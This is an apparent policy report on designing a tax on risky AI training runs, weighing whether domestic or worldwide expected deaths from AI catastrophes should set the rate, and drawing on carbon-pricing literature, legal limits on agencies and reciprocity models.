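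**Extinction.** If everyone dies, the domestic share of deaths is the country's share of world population. For the United States this is 330 million ÷ 8 billion, or 4.1 percent, so the global death toll is about 24 times the domestic one. For a country of ten million people, the share is about 0.1 percent and the global toll is 800 times the domestic one. This calculation needs no regional model, and there are no survivors to suffer indirect losses.

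Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and they assume that everyone is equally likely to die in it. If five billion of the eight billion people alive died, every country would lose five-eighths of its population, which for the United States is about 206 million people. The US share of the deaths would still be 4.1 percent, because under this assumption it equals the US share of the world's population however many people die.

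Shulman and Thornley assume a world population of nine billion, which they don't expect to be exceeded before 2035. They find that cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. The same cut would save five million lives worldwide, so the US share is 3.6 percent. This is lower than 4.1 percent almost entirely because the assumed population is larger. The assumption that deaths would be spread evenly across the world's population matters more, and it is only a simplification. A famine, for example, would probably kill fewer people in countries that export food.

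**An engineered pandemic that rich countries contain better.** Let p be a country's share of world population and r its death rate divided by the death rate in the rest of the world. Its share of deaths is then

p × r ÷ (p × r + 1 − p)

Suppose someone uses an AI model to design a pathogen that kills 2 percent of Americans and 10 percent of everyone else, so that r is 0.2. It would kill 6.6 million people in the United States and 767 million abroad. The US share of deaths is 0.9 percent, and the global toll is about 117 times the domestic one.

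But a wealthy country can still contain a pathogen poorly. Shulman and Thornley cite more than 1.2 million confirmed US deaths from COVID-19, about one for every 275 residents. The country where a pathogen first escapes might also do worse than others, and many of the leading AI developers are American. If the two death rates were reversed, 33 million Americans and 153 million other people would die, and the US share of deaths would be 18 percent.

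If an attack kills ten million people and none of them is in the United States, the domestic share of the harm is zero. A tax that counts only domestic deaths would charge a developer nothing for a training run that made such an attack more likely, and the charge would still be zero if the attack killed a hundred million people abroad.

Indirect deaths could raise the domestic share slightly. An attack of this size might cut off supplies of medicine or start a war. If these effects killed one American in 10,000, they would add 33,000 domestic deaths and bring the share to 0.3 percent.

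| Catastrophe | Deaths worldwide | Deaths in the United States | Domestic share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 8 billion | 330 million | 4.1% |
| Five billion deaths, spread evenly | 5 billion | 206 million | 4.1% |
| Pandemic, better contained in the US | 774 million | 6.6 million | 0.9% |
| Attack abroad, no indirect deaths | 10 million | 0 | 0% |

A single training run could add to several of these risks at once. The combined share is total expected deaths at home divided by total expected deaths everywhere, so it depends on how many people each disaster would kill as well as how likely it is. Suppose the run makes the pandemic ten times as likely as extinction and the attack abroad a hundred times as likely. The combined share is 2.4 percent, although extinction accounts for fewer than one in a hundred of the expected catastrophes. Without the extinction risk, the share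 falls to 0.8 percent. People who disagree about whether AI could kill everyone will therefore disagree about the domestic share, by a factor of about three in this example.

### Shares of deaths and shares of money

The percentages in the table are shares of deaths, which are also shares of monetary harm if every death has the same value. The carbon estimates are shares of monetary harm, and the newer ones don't value all deaths equally. Fraas and colleagues explain that EPA used an income elasticity of 1.0, so a death in a country with half the US income per person counts half as much as an American death.

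Deaths, the only health harm counted in these models, make up $179 of the $233 total in DSCIM and $104 of the $219 total in GIVE. Each American death is given a higher dollar value than most others, so the US share of climate deaths is probably smaller than its 6 or 7 percent share of the harm in dollars.

The same valuation would greatly change the domestic share for extinction. With an elasticity of 1.0, the value of a death is proportional to average income in the victim's country. If everyone dies, a country's deaths multiplied by its average income equal its national income, so its share of the monetary loss is its share of world income. If the working group's 23 percent from 2010 still held, the United States would have 4 percent of the deaths and 23 percent of the monetary loss. The global charge would be about 4 times the domestic one instead of 24 times. Allocating damage in proportion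 to economic output was the cruder of the two methods for carbon, but for extinction it follows directly from the formula.

Uneven death rates still matter under this valuation. In the pandemic example, the US share of the harm, measured in money, would be about 6 percent if foreign deaths were spread evenly over the rest of the world. The US share would still be zero for an attack with no American victims, direct or indirect.

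### Who counts as domestic

All these shares depend on who counts as domestic. The 2003 circular includes both citizens and residents, while climate models go by where the damage occurs, which leaves out Americans living abroad. The models also don't cover all US territory. EPA notes that its estimates omit Guam, where flooding already disrupts a naval base.

For extinction, the choice of whom to count hardly changes the US share of deaths. According to EPA, about 9 million US citizens lived abroad in 2020. Adding them to the 330 million residents raises the share from 4.1 to 4.2 percent. Counting only citizens would exclude some residents. If it excluded 20 million of the 330 million, an illustrative figure, the share would fall to 3.9 percent.

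The 9 million American citizens who live abroad are about 0.12 percent of the people outside the United States, so an attack that killed ten million people there at random would kill about 12,000 Americans. A domestic tax would charge for those 12,000 deaths if it counted citizens abroad, but not if it counted only residents. Either way, it would leave out the other 9,988,000.

Foreign workers at an American AI laboratory are harder to classify. Under the circular, an Indian researcher living in California on a work visa would count because they are a resident, but a colleague doing the same job from Bangalore would not. Legislators would have to decide whether to count someone who visits for three months. These workers are too few to affect the tax rate for a global catastrophe, since even 10,000 of them would equal only 0.003 percent of the US population. But they could be a large part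 of the death toll if an accident killed only people in or near the laboratory.

A better reason to leave them out may be that they are employees. A corrective tax covers harm to outsiders, and employees are not outsiders. Their wages may already include some payment for the danger, as the wage studies behind the VSL assume. This reasoning also excludes American employees, but it does not exclude employees' families and neighbors of any nationality.

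Ownership is another possible boundary for the harm a country counts. After the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, the settlement defined the damage as harm to natural resources that the United States or Alaska owned, managed or controlled. Gayer and Viscusi point out that studies of the loss estimated its effect on Americans but not on Canadians or Japanese. An ownership test can work for fisheries and beaches, which have an owner or manager, but it doesn't settle whose deaths to count.

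US agencies already count some costs to foreigners. EPA notes that agencies include the full cost of complying with a regulation for firms operating in the United States, even when foreign owners, employees or customers bear part of it. If agencies treated an AI tax the same way but counted only domestic deaths, a foreign shareholder's lost profit would count against the tax, while that shareholder's death in a catastrophe would not count in its favor. Gayer and Viscusi make the reverse complaint about climate policy, arguing that a government that counts benefits to the whole world should also count costs to the whole world.

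## Whether foreign deaths should count

If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, a US government that counted all the deaths would count about 24 times as many as one that counted only domestic deaths. Whether it should count foreign deaths is a question of standing, meaning whose gains and losses matter in the analysis. Cost-benefit analysis cannot settle this question, because an analyst must know whom to include before adding up gains and losses. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, whose utilitarianism underlies the method, wrote of the greatest happiness of the greatest number, and Gayer and Viscusi ask who belongs to that number. They suggest that the answer depends on a society's ethical consensus, especially as reflected in people's legal rights.

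### Three claims about foreign deaths

People who want foreign deaths to matter can mean at least three things. The first is that foreigners have standing, so a Kenyan's risk of death counts because it is a loss to the Kenyan. The second is that only Americans have standing, but the government should count what they would pay to protect Kenyans. The third is only that the government should report foreign deaths next to the main total without adding them to it, as the 2003 circular told agencies to do.

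Reporting foreign benefits separately can affect a regulation, because an official who sees a large foreign benefit beside a small domestic one may decide differently. But a tax needs a single rate, and foreign deaths left out of the calculation don't change it. At most, reporting them separately might persuade legislators to change the formula.

Rowell (2015), in *Foreign Impacts and Climate Change*, distinguishes standing (whose preferences count) from scope (where the harm occurs). The US government can count an American's wish for relatives in Mexico to survive without giving any foreigner standing. It would have to give foreigners standing to count a Mexican's wish for relatives in Texas to survive, even though those deaths would occur in the United States.

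Given this distinction, the global carbon figure, then centrally $37 a tonne, could mean two things. Either foreigners had standing, or only Americans did but they cared as much about harm to foreigners as the foreigners themselves did. Rowell notes that the working group never said which it meant.

Rowell proposes an "internalization factor" for the share of foreign harm that a country treats as its own. Calling it a and adding it to the formula for the AI charge gives

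T = Δp × [D_h × v_h + a × (D_1 × v_1 + D_2 × v_2 + …)]

The domestic charge sets a, the weight on a foreign death relative to an American one, to 0, and the global charge sets it to 1. If foreigners have full standing, a is 1 regardless of how Americans feel about them. If only Americans have standing, a depends on how much they care about foreigners, which has to be measured.

### The case for a domestic count

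Gayer and Viscusi argue that an analysis should cover the people who bear the cost of the policy. A state government deciding how to spend money counts the benefits to its own residents, not to those of neighboring states. It counts all its residents, including those who pay nothing towards the particular policy. Smokers who pay cigarette taxes, for example, get no extra say in how the government spends the revenue. By this reasoning, because Americans bear the costs of an American climate rule, the government should compare those costs with the benefits to Americans.

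This principle suits decisions about spending better than decisions about harm. A state that builds a park without considering people in neighbouring countries leaves them no worse off, but a state that lets a factory poison a river harms the people downstream whether or not it counts them. A risky training run is more like the factory, because most of the expected deaths it would cause through extinction would be of foreigners.

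The premise about who pays is also weaker for a tax than for most regulations. An American developer would probably pass part of an AI tax on to foreign customers and shareholders, while all the revenue would go to the US Treasury. Americans would still lose the benefits of any runs the tax prevented.

Gayer and Viscusi also object that foreign governments pay nothing towards the benefits their residents would receive. Within a country, the national government can pay a state to act for the benefit of people in other states. Suppose that cleaning up a river would cost a state $100 million and bring benefits of $60 million to its residents and $80 million to people downstream. The state would not do it alone, but if a federal grant covered half the cost, it would pay $50 million for $60 million of benefits and go ahead. Nobody offers the United States such a grant for reducing its emissions,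 and Gayer and Viscusi write that without one, standard practice is to ignore benefits abroad.

The example explains why a self-interested state would ignore its neighbors, but it doesn't show that doing so is right. Refusing the cleanup saves the state $100 million and leaves $140 million of damage in place. Gayer and Viscusi agree that a globally efficient carbon policy would count the full global cost, but they deny that this obliges one country to do so at its own expense. Applied to AI, their argument implies that the United States has no reason to count the danger to Kenyans unless Kenya offers something in return. A corrective tax is based on the opposite assumption, that whoever creates the danger should pay for it.

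Another argument against counting foreign deaths is that US statutes are about the nation's welfare. The Clean Air Act's stated purpose is to protect "the Nation's air resources" for the health and welfare of "its population". The National Environmental Policy Act refers to "present and future generations of Americans". The Fifth Circuit relied on similar wording in the Toxic Substances Control Act when it ruled on asbestos in *Corrosion Proof Fittings*. Gayer and Viscusi don't claim that the Clean Air Act forbids a global figure, but they see a mismatch in using the world's preferences to carry out laws that Congress based on domestic ones. This is a reason for an agency to be cautious, but a much weaker one for legislators deciding what a new statute should say.

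Gayer and Viscusi also worry about precedent. They warn that if agencies weighed foreigners and citizens equally in every policy, they would redirect resources in ways that the citizens paying for them do not want. Mercury and sulfur dioxide cross borders, yet EPA has never given harm to foreigners from these pollutants the same weight as harm to Americans. Rowell gives the example of ozone. An American analysis ignores the death of a Canadian killed by ozone from the United States but counts a death from American carbon dioxide. This is inconsistent, but agencies could also fix it by counting the Canadian in both cases. And a government can count the harm that its industries do abroad without giving foreigners an equal claim on its highway or hospital budgets.

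### The case for counting harm to foreigners

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, defends the global count. In *Climate Change Cosmopolitanism* (2022), he considers four arguments for it. He rejects the arguments that nobody knows enough to calculate a domestic figure and that harm abroad eventually reaches Americans. He finds the other two stronger, though open to plausible objections. One is reciprocity, since all countries would lose if each counted only its own damage. The other is that the United States has a moral obligation to take account of the harm it does to people elsewhere.

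In *Climate Justice in Theory and Practice* (2025), Sunstein rests this argument on two premises. One is that each person should count equally, wherever and whenever they live, an idea he takes from John Stuart Mill. The other is that a nation should consider the harm it does to other nations when deciding what to do.

Equal counting demands far more than the premise about harm. A government that always applied it would have to spend its health budget wherever the money saved the most lives, which would often be abroad. Someone who accepts the premise about harm can still believe that governments may favor their own citizens when they hand out help, as long as they don't ignore the people their industries endanger. *Of Climate Justice and Magical Realism*, a review of the book from which Sunstein adapted the essay, describes utilitarianism and welfare as the book's ultimate ethical guides.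 But the premise about harm doesn't depend on utilitarianism, so people who reject that theory can still accept a global charge.

Sunstein names nationalism as perhaps the most important objection. People in Britain do not think they owe the people of Ethiopia as much as they owe one another, and Sunstein does not oppose nationalism as such. But such ties seem to matter more for helping people than for harming them. Parents may spend more on their own children than on the neighbors' children, but that does not entitle them to save money by dumping rubbish in the neighbors' garden.

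Another objection is that the harm may not be the kind of wrong that creates an obligation. In *Global Warming and Social Justice*, Posner and Sunstein (2008) accepted that there were good reasons to cut emissions but denied that corrective justice was one, because climate change does not fit the standard idea of a tort (a wrong for which the victim can sue). Sunstein now writes that the corrective justice argument has problems but is "more right than wrong".

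AI risk fits the idea of a tort better than climate change does in that it is fairly easy to tell who created a given risk. Few companies carry out the largest training runs, whereas billions of people have contributed to climate change over several generations. But a tort normally involves an injury, and here AI risk fits worse, because almost no training runs will cause a catastrophe. A tax on expected deaths avoids that problem because it charges for the risk itself.

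The tax also does less than the moral argument would require. As Sunstein explains that argument in Harvard Law School's *The social cost of carbon*, a country that harms another's citizens must stop and compensate them. A corrective tax requires neither, since the developer may continue if the run is worth more than the charge, and the taxing country may keep the revenue.

Gayer and Viscusi's case is most convincing when a government withholds help. If the United States spends nothing on malaria in Kenya, Kenyans are no worse off than if the United States did not exist. An American training run that adds to the risk of extinction does make them worse off. Most had no vote on the rules that allowed it, and many will gain little from the product. A 1965 House report on the Clean Air Act, which Rowell quotes, similarly treated it as a matter of conscience for the United States to protect neighboring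 countries from ordinary pollution they had no legal power to stop.

The comparison with pollution has limits. Some foreigners gain a great deal from using American AI, and some live in countries whose own AI projects endanger Americans. If a foreign developer would train an equally dangerous model anyway, the American training run may also add little risk. These points may justify subtracting foreigners' gains, negotiating with their governments, or using a lower Δp, but they don't justify valuing a foreign death at zero.

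### How much Americans care about foreign deaths

A government that gives standing only to its own citizens may still have to count foreign deaths, because its citizens may care about them. Gayer and Viscusi accept this in principle and give floods in Venice and famines in Africa as examples. They expect foreign harm to get only a fraction of the weight of domestic harm, since people spend far more on themselves than they give to charity.

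Dana (2010), in *Valuing Foreign Lives and Settlements*, argues that cost-benefit analysis breaks its own rules if it leaves out what a country's people would pay to protect foreigners. The method counts whatever people would pay for, including fancy sneakers and gigantic cars, without asking whether they ought to want it, so it should also count a wish to save foreigners from a flood. Some economists object that counting altruism can count the same benefit twice, once for the person saved and once for the person who cares. Dana answers that this cannot happen in a domestic analysis, because such an analysis leaves out the value that foreigners put on their own lives. Rowell and Wexler (2014), in *Valuing Foreign Lives*, also recommend valuing foreign lives by default at what a country's own people would pay to protect them.

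Dana reports that Eric Posner and Sunstein had once suggested leaving this concern out because it was likely to be too small to justify the trouble of measuring it. But even a small weight can matter if most of the deaths are abroad. Extinction would kill about 23 people in other countries for every person in the United States. If every death had the same money value before weighting, the two weights that researchers have inferred from foreign aid would give these results:

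- With a weight of 1/8, foreign deaths add 2.9 times the domestic total, so the charge is 3.9 times the domestic charge.
- With a weight of 1/2000, foreign deaths add about 1 percent to the domestic charge.

The weights of one-eighth and 1/2000 differ by a factor of 250, although both come from the same economists. In *Why World Redistribution Fails*, Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki compared actual foreign aid with the much larger transfers that an ideal world income tax would make. They concluded that the United States either cares very little about people in the poorest countries or expects most aid to be wasted. Their figure of 1/2000 is a lower limit that combines both explanations. If nine-tenths of aid were wasted, the weight on a foreigner's welfare would be 1/200. Dana takes the figure of one-eighth from the published version of their study and describes it as an average for foreign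 lives.

Dana doubts that foreign aid reveals how much Americans care about people abroad. Some may give less because they expect others to give or fear that corrupt officials will take the money. A more basic problem with using aid as evidence for an AI tax is that people who are reluctant to send money to strangers may be much more reluctant to put those strangers in danger.

Dana also ran two online surveys. In one, 406 people read that a heat wave might kill thousands of residents of an unnamed city, and said how much they would give a charity to move the residents to safety. Different versions put the city in the United States, Europe, Africa, Southeast Asia or Latin America. The other survey, of 274 people, was about a flood that would destroy a historic city after its residents had left. In every version, at least 65 percent of people said they would give a dollar or more. In the heat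 wave survey, the American city had the highest average, but only its lead over the Latin American city was statistically significant, at 0.77 points on a seven-point scale.

The evidence for the similarity, which Dana finds striking, is fairly weak. Each point on the scale stood for a range of dollars, such as $1 to $10 or $10.01 to $50, so a gap of less than one point could reflect a several-fold difference in giving. Only about 80 people answered each version of the heat wave survey, too few to detect modest differences reliably. The donations were also hypothetical. The results make a weight of zero hard to believe, as Dana argues, but they do not establish that the weight is close to one.

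*Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) reports a much larger survey, of about 64,000 people in 60 countries. Respondents divided a hypothetical $1,000 between someone from their own country and someone from anywhere in the world, both with the same standard of living. On average, they favored the compatriot by a relatively large margin. However, about 26 percent split the money equally in every question, including those that involved people closer to them, such as relatives or neighbors.

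Those respondents were dividing money, and no lives were at risk. The experiment in *Weighing Lives in War* is closer to the case of an AI tax because it asked about deaths that Americans would cause, in a fictional US military operation in Afghanistan. Americans were significantly more willing to accept the accidental deaths of foreign civilians than of American ones, and many did so while recognizing that it was morally problematic. This suggests that people give foreign deaths less weight than domestic ones even when their own country does the killing.

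The weight people give to foreign deaths may also depend on whether they see the other country as a competitor. Mutz and Lee, in *How Much is One American Worth?*, describe a 2008 study by Pratto and Glasford in which Americans valued American and foreign lives equally unless the two nations' outcomes were in competition, in which case they valued American lives more. A survey about deaths in China would therefore probably produce a lower weight if it mentioned a race to build AI.

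None of these researchers measured what Americans would pay to stop their own companies from endangering foreigners. Gayer and Viscusi wrote in 2016 that there was no sound empirical basis for setting the weight, and the later studies do not provide one. Altruism gives a strong reason to reject a weight of zero, but a government that based the weight in its tax formula on altruism would have to choose the number largely by judgment.

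The government would also have to decide whether to follow its citizens' prejudices. Dana's respondents offered significantly more to the European city than to the Latin American one, and Americans in the war experiment accepted Afghan civilian deaths more readily than Indian ones. A tax based on these preferences would charge less for endangering some nationalities than others. Dana acknowledges the ethical problem but points out that the usual practice of valuing every foreign life at zero is hardly better. The problem does not arise if foreigners have standing in their own right, because the weight given to their deaths then does not depend on what Americans think of them.

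### Whether foreign gains from AI must count too

Gayer and Viscusi insist that global benefits and global costs be treated symmetrically. This matters for an AI tax too, because the tax might prevent training runs that would have led to new medicines or cheap services for people in other countries. Counting these lost gains lowers the tax in some cases but not in others.

Whether the tax should be reduced for benefits to foreigners depends mostly on whether the developer is paid for them. A corrective tax covers effects that the developer ignores. If a hospital in Nairobi pays an American company for a diagnostic service, the company already considers that revenue when it decides whether to train the model, so subtracting the payment from the tax would count it twice. Foreign shareholders' profits need not be subtracted either, for the same reason.

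Other gains never reach the developer. Scientists may publish discoveries that they made with the model, and customers often pay less than a service is worth to them. A company deciding whether to carry out a whole training run has no financial reason to consider this extra value, so a corrective charge should. Let H be the expected harm from the run and B the gains for which the developer receives no payment, with the subscripts h for home and f for all foreign countries. Then

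domestic charge = H_h − B_h

global charge = H_h + H_f − B_h − B_f

Giving foreigners standing raises the charge if H_f is larger than B_f and lowers it if H_f is smaller.

Suppose that a run adds a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction, or eight expected deaths, 0.33 of them in the United States, and that it also leads to a drug that is free in poor countries and saves ten people there. If every life has the same value and there are no other unpaid gains, the developer pays for 0.33 deaths under a domestic count. Under a global count, the run saves two more lives than it is expected to take, so the developer should receive a subsidy. But if the run adds a one-in-a-million risk, it causes 8,000 expected deaths, and the ten lives saved reduce the global charge by only about 0.1 percent.

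The symmetry objection is therefore strongest for runs that add very little risk (a small Δp). Accepting it also means Δp no longer cancels in the ratio of the global charge to the domestic one, because Δp multiplies the harms but not the gains. People who disagree about how dangerous a run is may then disagree about whether counting foreigners raises the tax.

Only gains that the run adds should count. If another model would have led to the same drug a year later, the gain is the lives saved during that year. The tax might also not prevent the gain, for example if a smaller and safer model could have led to the drug.

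Some people who think a country must answer for the harm it does may reject the subtraction. Saving ten patients in Kenya does not obviously entitle a company to put people in Peru at risk. But cost-benefit analysis allows this kind of trade, including among Americans. A government that uses this method to set the tax cannot consistently count foreign deaths while ignoring foreign gains.

### Legal limits on agencies and on Congress

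Even if a government ought to count foreign deaths, its agencies may lack the legal power to do so. Rowell argues that agencies failed to examine this question when they adopted the global carbon figure. The working group never said which statutes it considered ambiguous. In Rowell's view, each agency has to study the law it administers, because a president's guidance cannot give an agency powers that Congress did not grant.

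The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 shows how uncertain the answer can be. Congress passed it after the 1973 oil embargo to make the United States less dependent on foreign oil, which suggests a domestic focus. But amendments in 2007 linked cuts in global greenhouse gas emissions to American foreign policy and energy security. The act also lets the energy secretary consider any "other factors" the secretary finds relevant when setting efficiency standards.

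The Department of Energy used the global figure in a proposed standard for walk-in coolers and freezers without explaining why. It could have used this clause to justify the figure, but it reported that it had found no other relevant factors. Rowell warned that such rules were open to challenge. But a year later, in *Zero Zone*, the Seventh Circuit upheld the department's use of the global figure for commercial refrigerators.

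The Clean Air Act has one short section on harm to other countries, section 115. It sets out how EPA should respond when American pollution endangers public health or welfare abroad, but it applies only to countries that give the United States essentially the same rights. EPA had never used it when Rowell wrote in 2015. The section could be evidence that Congress wanted the government to protect foreigners, but Rowell finds it hard to avoid the opposite inference, that Congress dealt with foreign effects here and so excluded them from the rest of the act. Howard and Schwartz disagree, arguing that the Clean Air Act, the National Environmental Policy Act and a treaty the United States has ratified all commit it to considering global climate effects.

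An agency trying to charge for foreign deaths from AI under an existing law would probably face more resistance than climate regulators did. Rowell's analysis assumed that courts would accept any reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice the Supreme Court ended in 2024. Rowell also discusses *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), in which the Court wrote that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", meaning that it does not grant important powers in vague or minor clauses. The power to charge companies for expected deaths worldwide would surely be an important one.

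Most of these limits would not apply to a tax whose rate Congress set itself. An agency needs statutory authority, but Congress can write a new statute that covers deaths in every country. Executive orders and OMB circulars are instructions to agencies, and the Administrative Procedure Act's ban on "arbitrary and capricious" decisions applies to agencies, not to Congress. Gayer and Viscusi themselves write that a change in statutory guidance could help resolve the dispute over carbon.

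Congress would still have to obey the Constitution, which lets it tax to provide for "the general Welfare of the United States". A developer would seem to have a weak case in arguing that deaths in Kenya have nothing to do with American welfare, because the tax would apply to computing in the United States and raise money for the US Treasury. It also would not regulate anyone abroad. The working group made a similar point about carbon in 2010, when it wrote that using a global figure does not extend US law to other countries.

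If Congress let an agency calculate the tax without specifying whose deaths count, the limits on agencies would apply again. The statute would also need to say whether foreign deaths get full or partial weight, and whether the agency should subtract the gains from AI that foreigners don't pay for, since a developer facing a global charge would have good reason to ask for that.

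## Why a self-interested country might charge for more than its own deaths

A government that cares only about its own residents may still want to charge AI developers for more than domestic deaths. Training runs in other countries endanger those residents too, and the government may be able to get those countries to cut back by reducing its own training runs. This argument depends only on how other governments respond, not on moral claims about foreigners.

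The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh, describes the survival of the species as a global public good. Every country benefits when one country lowers the risk of extinction, but that country bears the cost, so each government has a reason to wait for others to pay for safer laboratories or stronger controls on frontier models. But Leigh also cites the economist Charles Jones, whose baseline model supports spending more than 8 percent of GDP on reducing AI's existential risk even if people care only about themselves.

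An example constructed for this reference shows how self-interest can leave everyone worse off. Two identical countries each have one risky AI project. Each project is worth $8 billion to the country that runs it and causes an expected loss of $5 billion in each country.

- If neither project goes ahead, both countries end up with zero.
- If only one goes ahead, its country gains $3 billion and the other loses $5 billion.
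- If both go ahead, each country gains $8 billion and loses $10 billion, so each is $2 billion worse off.

Each country is $3 billion better off running its own project, whatever the other does, so both go ahead and end up worse off than if neither had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A domestic charge of $5 billion would not stop either project, but a global charge of $10 billion would stop both.

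### Kotchen's model

In *Which Social Cost of Carbon?*, Kotchen (2016) works out when a self-interested country would charge for worldwide damage. In his model, a country gains from its own emissions, with each extra tonne worth less than the last, and suffers from the whole world's emissions. Here d is the damage one tonne does to the country, and A is the damage it does to all countries together.

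If no country expects to influence the others, each charges d, because that is all it loses from emitting one more tonne. Total emissions are then too high, since each tonne does damage worth A in total. The countries' combined gains would be largest if they all charged A.

Now suppose that a country expects others to cut γ tonnes for every tonne it cuts. Cutting one tonne spares it the damage from 1 + γ tonnes, so its best charge is

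d × (1 + γ)

This equals the global figure A when γ is (A − d) ÷ d. Kotchen uses a global figure of $40 a tonne, of which $4.24 falls on the United States. To charge $40 out of self-interest, the United States would have to expect other countries to cut 8.4 tonnes for each tonne it cuts ($35.76 ÷ $4.24). Kotchen accepts that this expectation may be wrong, but considers it just as arbitrary to assume that other countries won't respond at all.

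Countries can also cooperate because they deal with each other repeatedly. In another version of the model, all countries keep emissions low until one cheats, and then they all go back to charging only for domestic damage. In the two-country example, cheating gains a country $3 billion once and then costs it $2 billion in every later round. Cooperation lasts if each country values each round at least 60 percent as much as the one before. At exactly 60 percent, the later losses are worth $2 billion × (0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + …), or $3 billion, which equals the gain from cheating.

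That weight includes the chance of another round. The result also assumes that countries can see what the others have done, and Kotchen leaves imperfect monitoring to later research.

### Why countries disagree about a shared rate

Kotchen then asks what minimum charge each country would choose if it applied to all countries and each kept its own revenue. In general, a country would choose more than its domestic figure, because a higher minimum makes other countries cut emissions too, and it benefits from those cuts while paying only for its own.

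Countries would still disagree about the level. If emissions fall in a straight line as the charge rises, Kotchen's formula simplifies to

preferred shared charge = A × (the country's share of the damage ÷ its share of the cuts)

If the global figure is $40 a tonne, a country that suffers 10 percent of the damage and makes 5 percent of the cuts would want everyone to charge $80. That is more than the damage a tonne does, but other countries would bear most of the cost. A country with 10 percent of the damage and 20 percent of the cuts would want only $20.

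Kotchen estimates the charge that each of 15 countries and regions would prefer, from $13 for Eurasia to $91 for India. A majority vote would set the charge at $45, which is close to the true figure. But if every region had to be better off than without an agreement, the highest possible charge would be $21. At $40, China, Eurasia and South Africa would all lose unless other countries compensated them.

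Countries might disagree even more about AI. A few countries would make most of the cuts in frontier training, while most of the expected deaths from extinction would be in other countries. Under Kotchen's formula, a populous country with almost no frontier development, such as Nigeria, would want an extremely high shared charge. The formula probably overstates that charge, because it includes only what a country gains from its own activity, and Nigerians also benefit from AI that foreign companies develop.

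### Evidence of reciprocity on carbon

Howard and Schwartz argue, mainly on grounds of reciprocity, that the United States should count worldwide damage when it values carbon emissions. They say this can encourage other countries to do the same, either as one move in a tit-for-tat exchange or as a way to build a coalition of large emitters. By their account, most countries with climate policies already priced carbon above a rough estimate of their domestic damage, except China, India and Japan (outside Tokyo). Sweden and Germany valued a tonne emitted in 2030 at $167 to $168, more than three times the US figure.

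The United States gains a great deal from other countries' emissions cuts. Howard and Schwartz estimate that existing foreign policies prevented up to 24 billion tonnes of emissions in five years and brought Americans direct benefits of at least $60 billion to $231 billion. But these estimates don't show how many of the cuts depended on American policy. Sweden might tax carbon heavily whatever the United States does, and Howard and Schwartz acknowledge that governments may also set such taxes to raise money. They also report that economists disagree about which kind of game best describes climate negotiations.

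The argument also works in reverse. If the United States adopted a domestic figure and other countries responded by emitting more, the extra damage to Americans would arguably be a domestic cost of that choice, according to an article in Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future.

The climate reciprocity ratio is one attempt to measure the effect. It is the number of tonnes that other countries pledge to cut for every tonne the United States pledges to cut. The Climate Impact Lab, a research group, originally estimated it at 6.1 to 6.8. In Kotchen's formula, this would make the self-interested charge 7.1 to 7.8 times the domestic figure. In the GAO's comparison, global damage was about 7.3 times domestic damage, so the Lab could conclude that cutting a tonne at home was worth roughly the full global figure to Americans.

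Houser, Larsen and Greenstone (2023), in *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges to Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?*, found lower ratios for 2030. They compared each country's pledge with the International Energy Agency's 2014 projections, which they used to estimate emissions without the Paris Agreement. The United States had pledged to cut 1,350 million tonnes by 2030, other developed countries 1,571 million, and developing countries 3,685 million. The other countries' total of 5,256 million was 3.9 times the US figure. For the updated pledges of 2020 and 2021, the ratio was 2.5 or 3.0, depending on the baseline. For 2050 it was between 7.0 and 10.8, because many countries had promised to reach net zero emissions.

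Ratios of 2.5 to 3.9 would justify a charge 3.5 to 4.9 times the domestic figure, or about half to two-thirds of the global figure in the GAO comparison, but only if the American pledge had caused all the others. Houser and colleagues believe the United States was central to the Paris negotiations, and they see their results as support for considering global benefits. But they write that the estimates cannot be considered causal, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement.

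The ratio is a poor measure of influence. If halving the American pledge had left every other country's plans unchanged, the ratio would still have doubled to 7.8. Any other country could calculate its own ratio in the same way and take credit for many of the same cuts.

Countries also find it easier to pledge cuts than to make them. R Street's *Are other countries reciprocating U.S. climate promises?* compares the yearly emissions cuts countries needed to meet their new pledges with the actual yearly changes from 2014 to 2018. The United States needed to cut 240 million tonnes a year and had been cutting 40 million. Canada needed to cut 23 million, but its emissions had been rising by 4 million.

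More recently, according to the Niskanen Center's *America's fading carbon advantage*, countries including China, Brazil and Canada, along with the European Union, formed a coalition on carbon pricing without the United States at COP30, the 2025 UN climate conference. Their cooperation suggests that at least some of the foreign cuts counted in the ratio would have happened anyway.

### A rule for leakage and reciprocity

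Kotchen's formula accounts for cuts that other countries make in response, but a tax can also push activity abroad. The rule below is original to this report and includes both effects.

Suppose that a charge stops one unit of risky activity at home. A fraction L of that unit moves abroad instead of disappearing, which is leakage. Other countries also stop R units of their own because the first country acted, which is reciprocity. If a unit is equally dangerous wherever it takes place, worldwide activity falls by 1 − L + R units. Each of those units would have cost the home country its domestic charge, so

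self-interested charge = domestic charge × (1 − L + R)

Without leakage, this is the same as Kotchen's formula, with R in place of γ. With s again standing for the domestic share of the harm, the self-interested charge equals the full global charge when

R = 1/s − 1 + L

For extinction, with every death valued equally, the US share, s, is 4.1 percent, so 1/s is about 24.2. R would then have to be 23.2 without leakage, or 23.7 if half the activity moved abroad.

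| Case | L | R | Self-interested charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 0 | 0 | The domestic charge |
| Half the activity moves abroad | 0.5 | 0 | Half the domestic charge |
| Others stop three units for each unit stopped at home | 0 | 3 | 4 times the domestic charge |
| R needed for a full global charge in the United States | 0 | 23.2 | 24.2 times the domestic charge |

If the value of a death rose in proportion to income, the US share of the monetary loss might be about 23 percent, and R would need to be only 3.3.

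R also has an upper limit, which depends on the US share of the world's risky training. If the United States does half of that training, then even if everybody stopped, other countries would have stopped only one unit for each American unit. R would average 1, and the self-interested charge would be twice the domestic one. If the US share were a quarter, R could average 3. R could average 23.2 only if the US share were about 4 percent.

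R could be higher for a small first step, for example if China would adopt a large charge only after the United States had adopted a modest one. Other countries could also reciprocate by, for example, securing laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. But for a country that does much of the world's frontier development, reciprocity on training alone would almost certainly not justify a full global charge for extinction that values all deaths equally.

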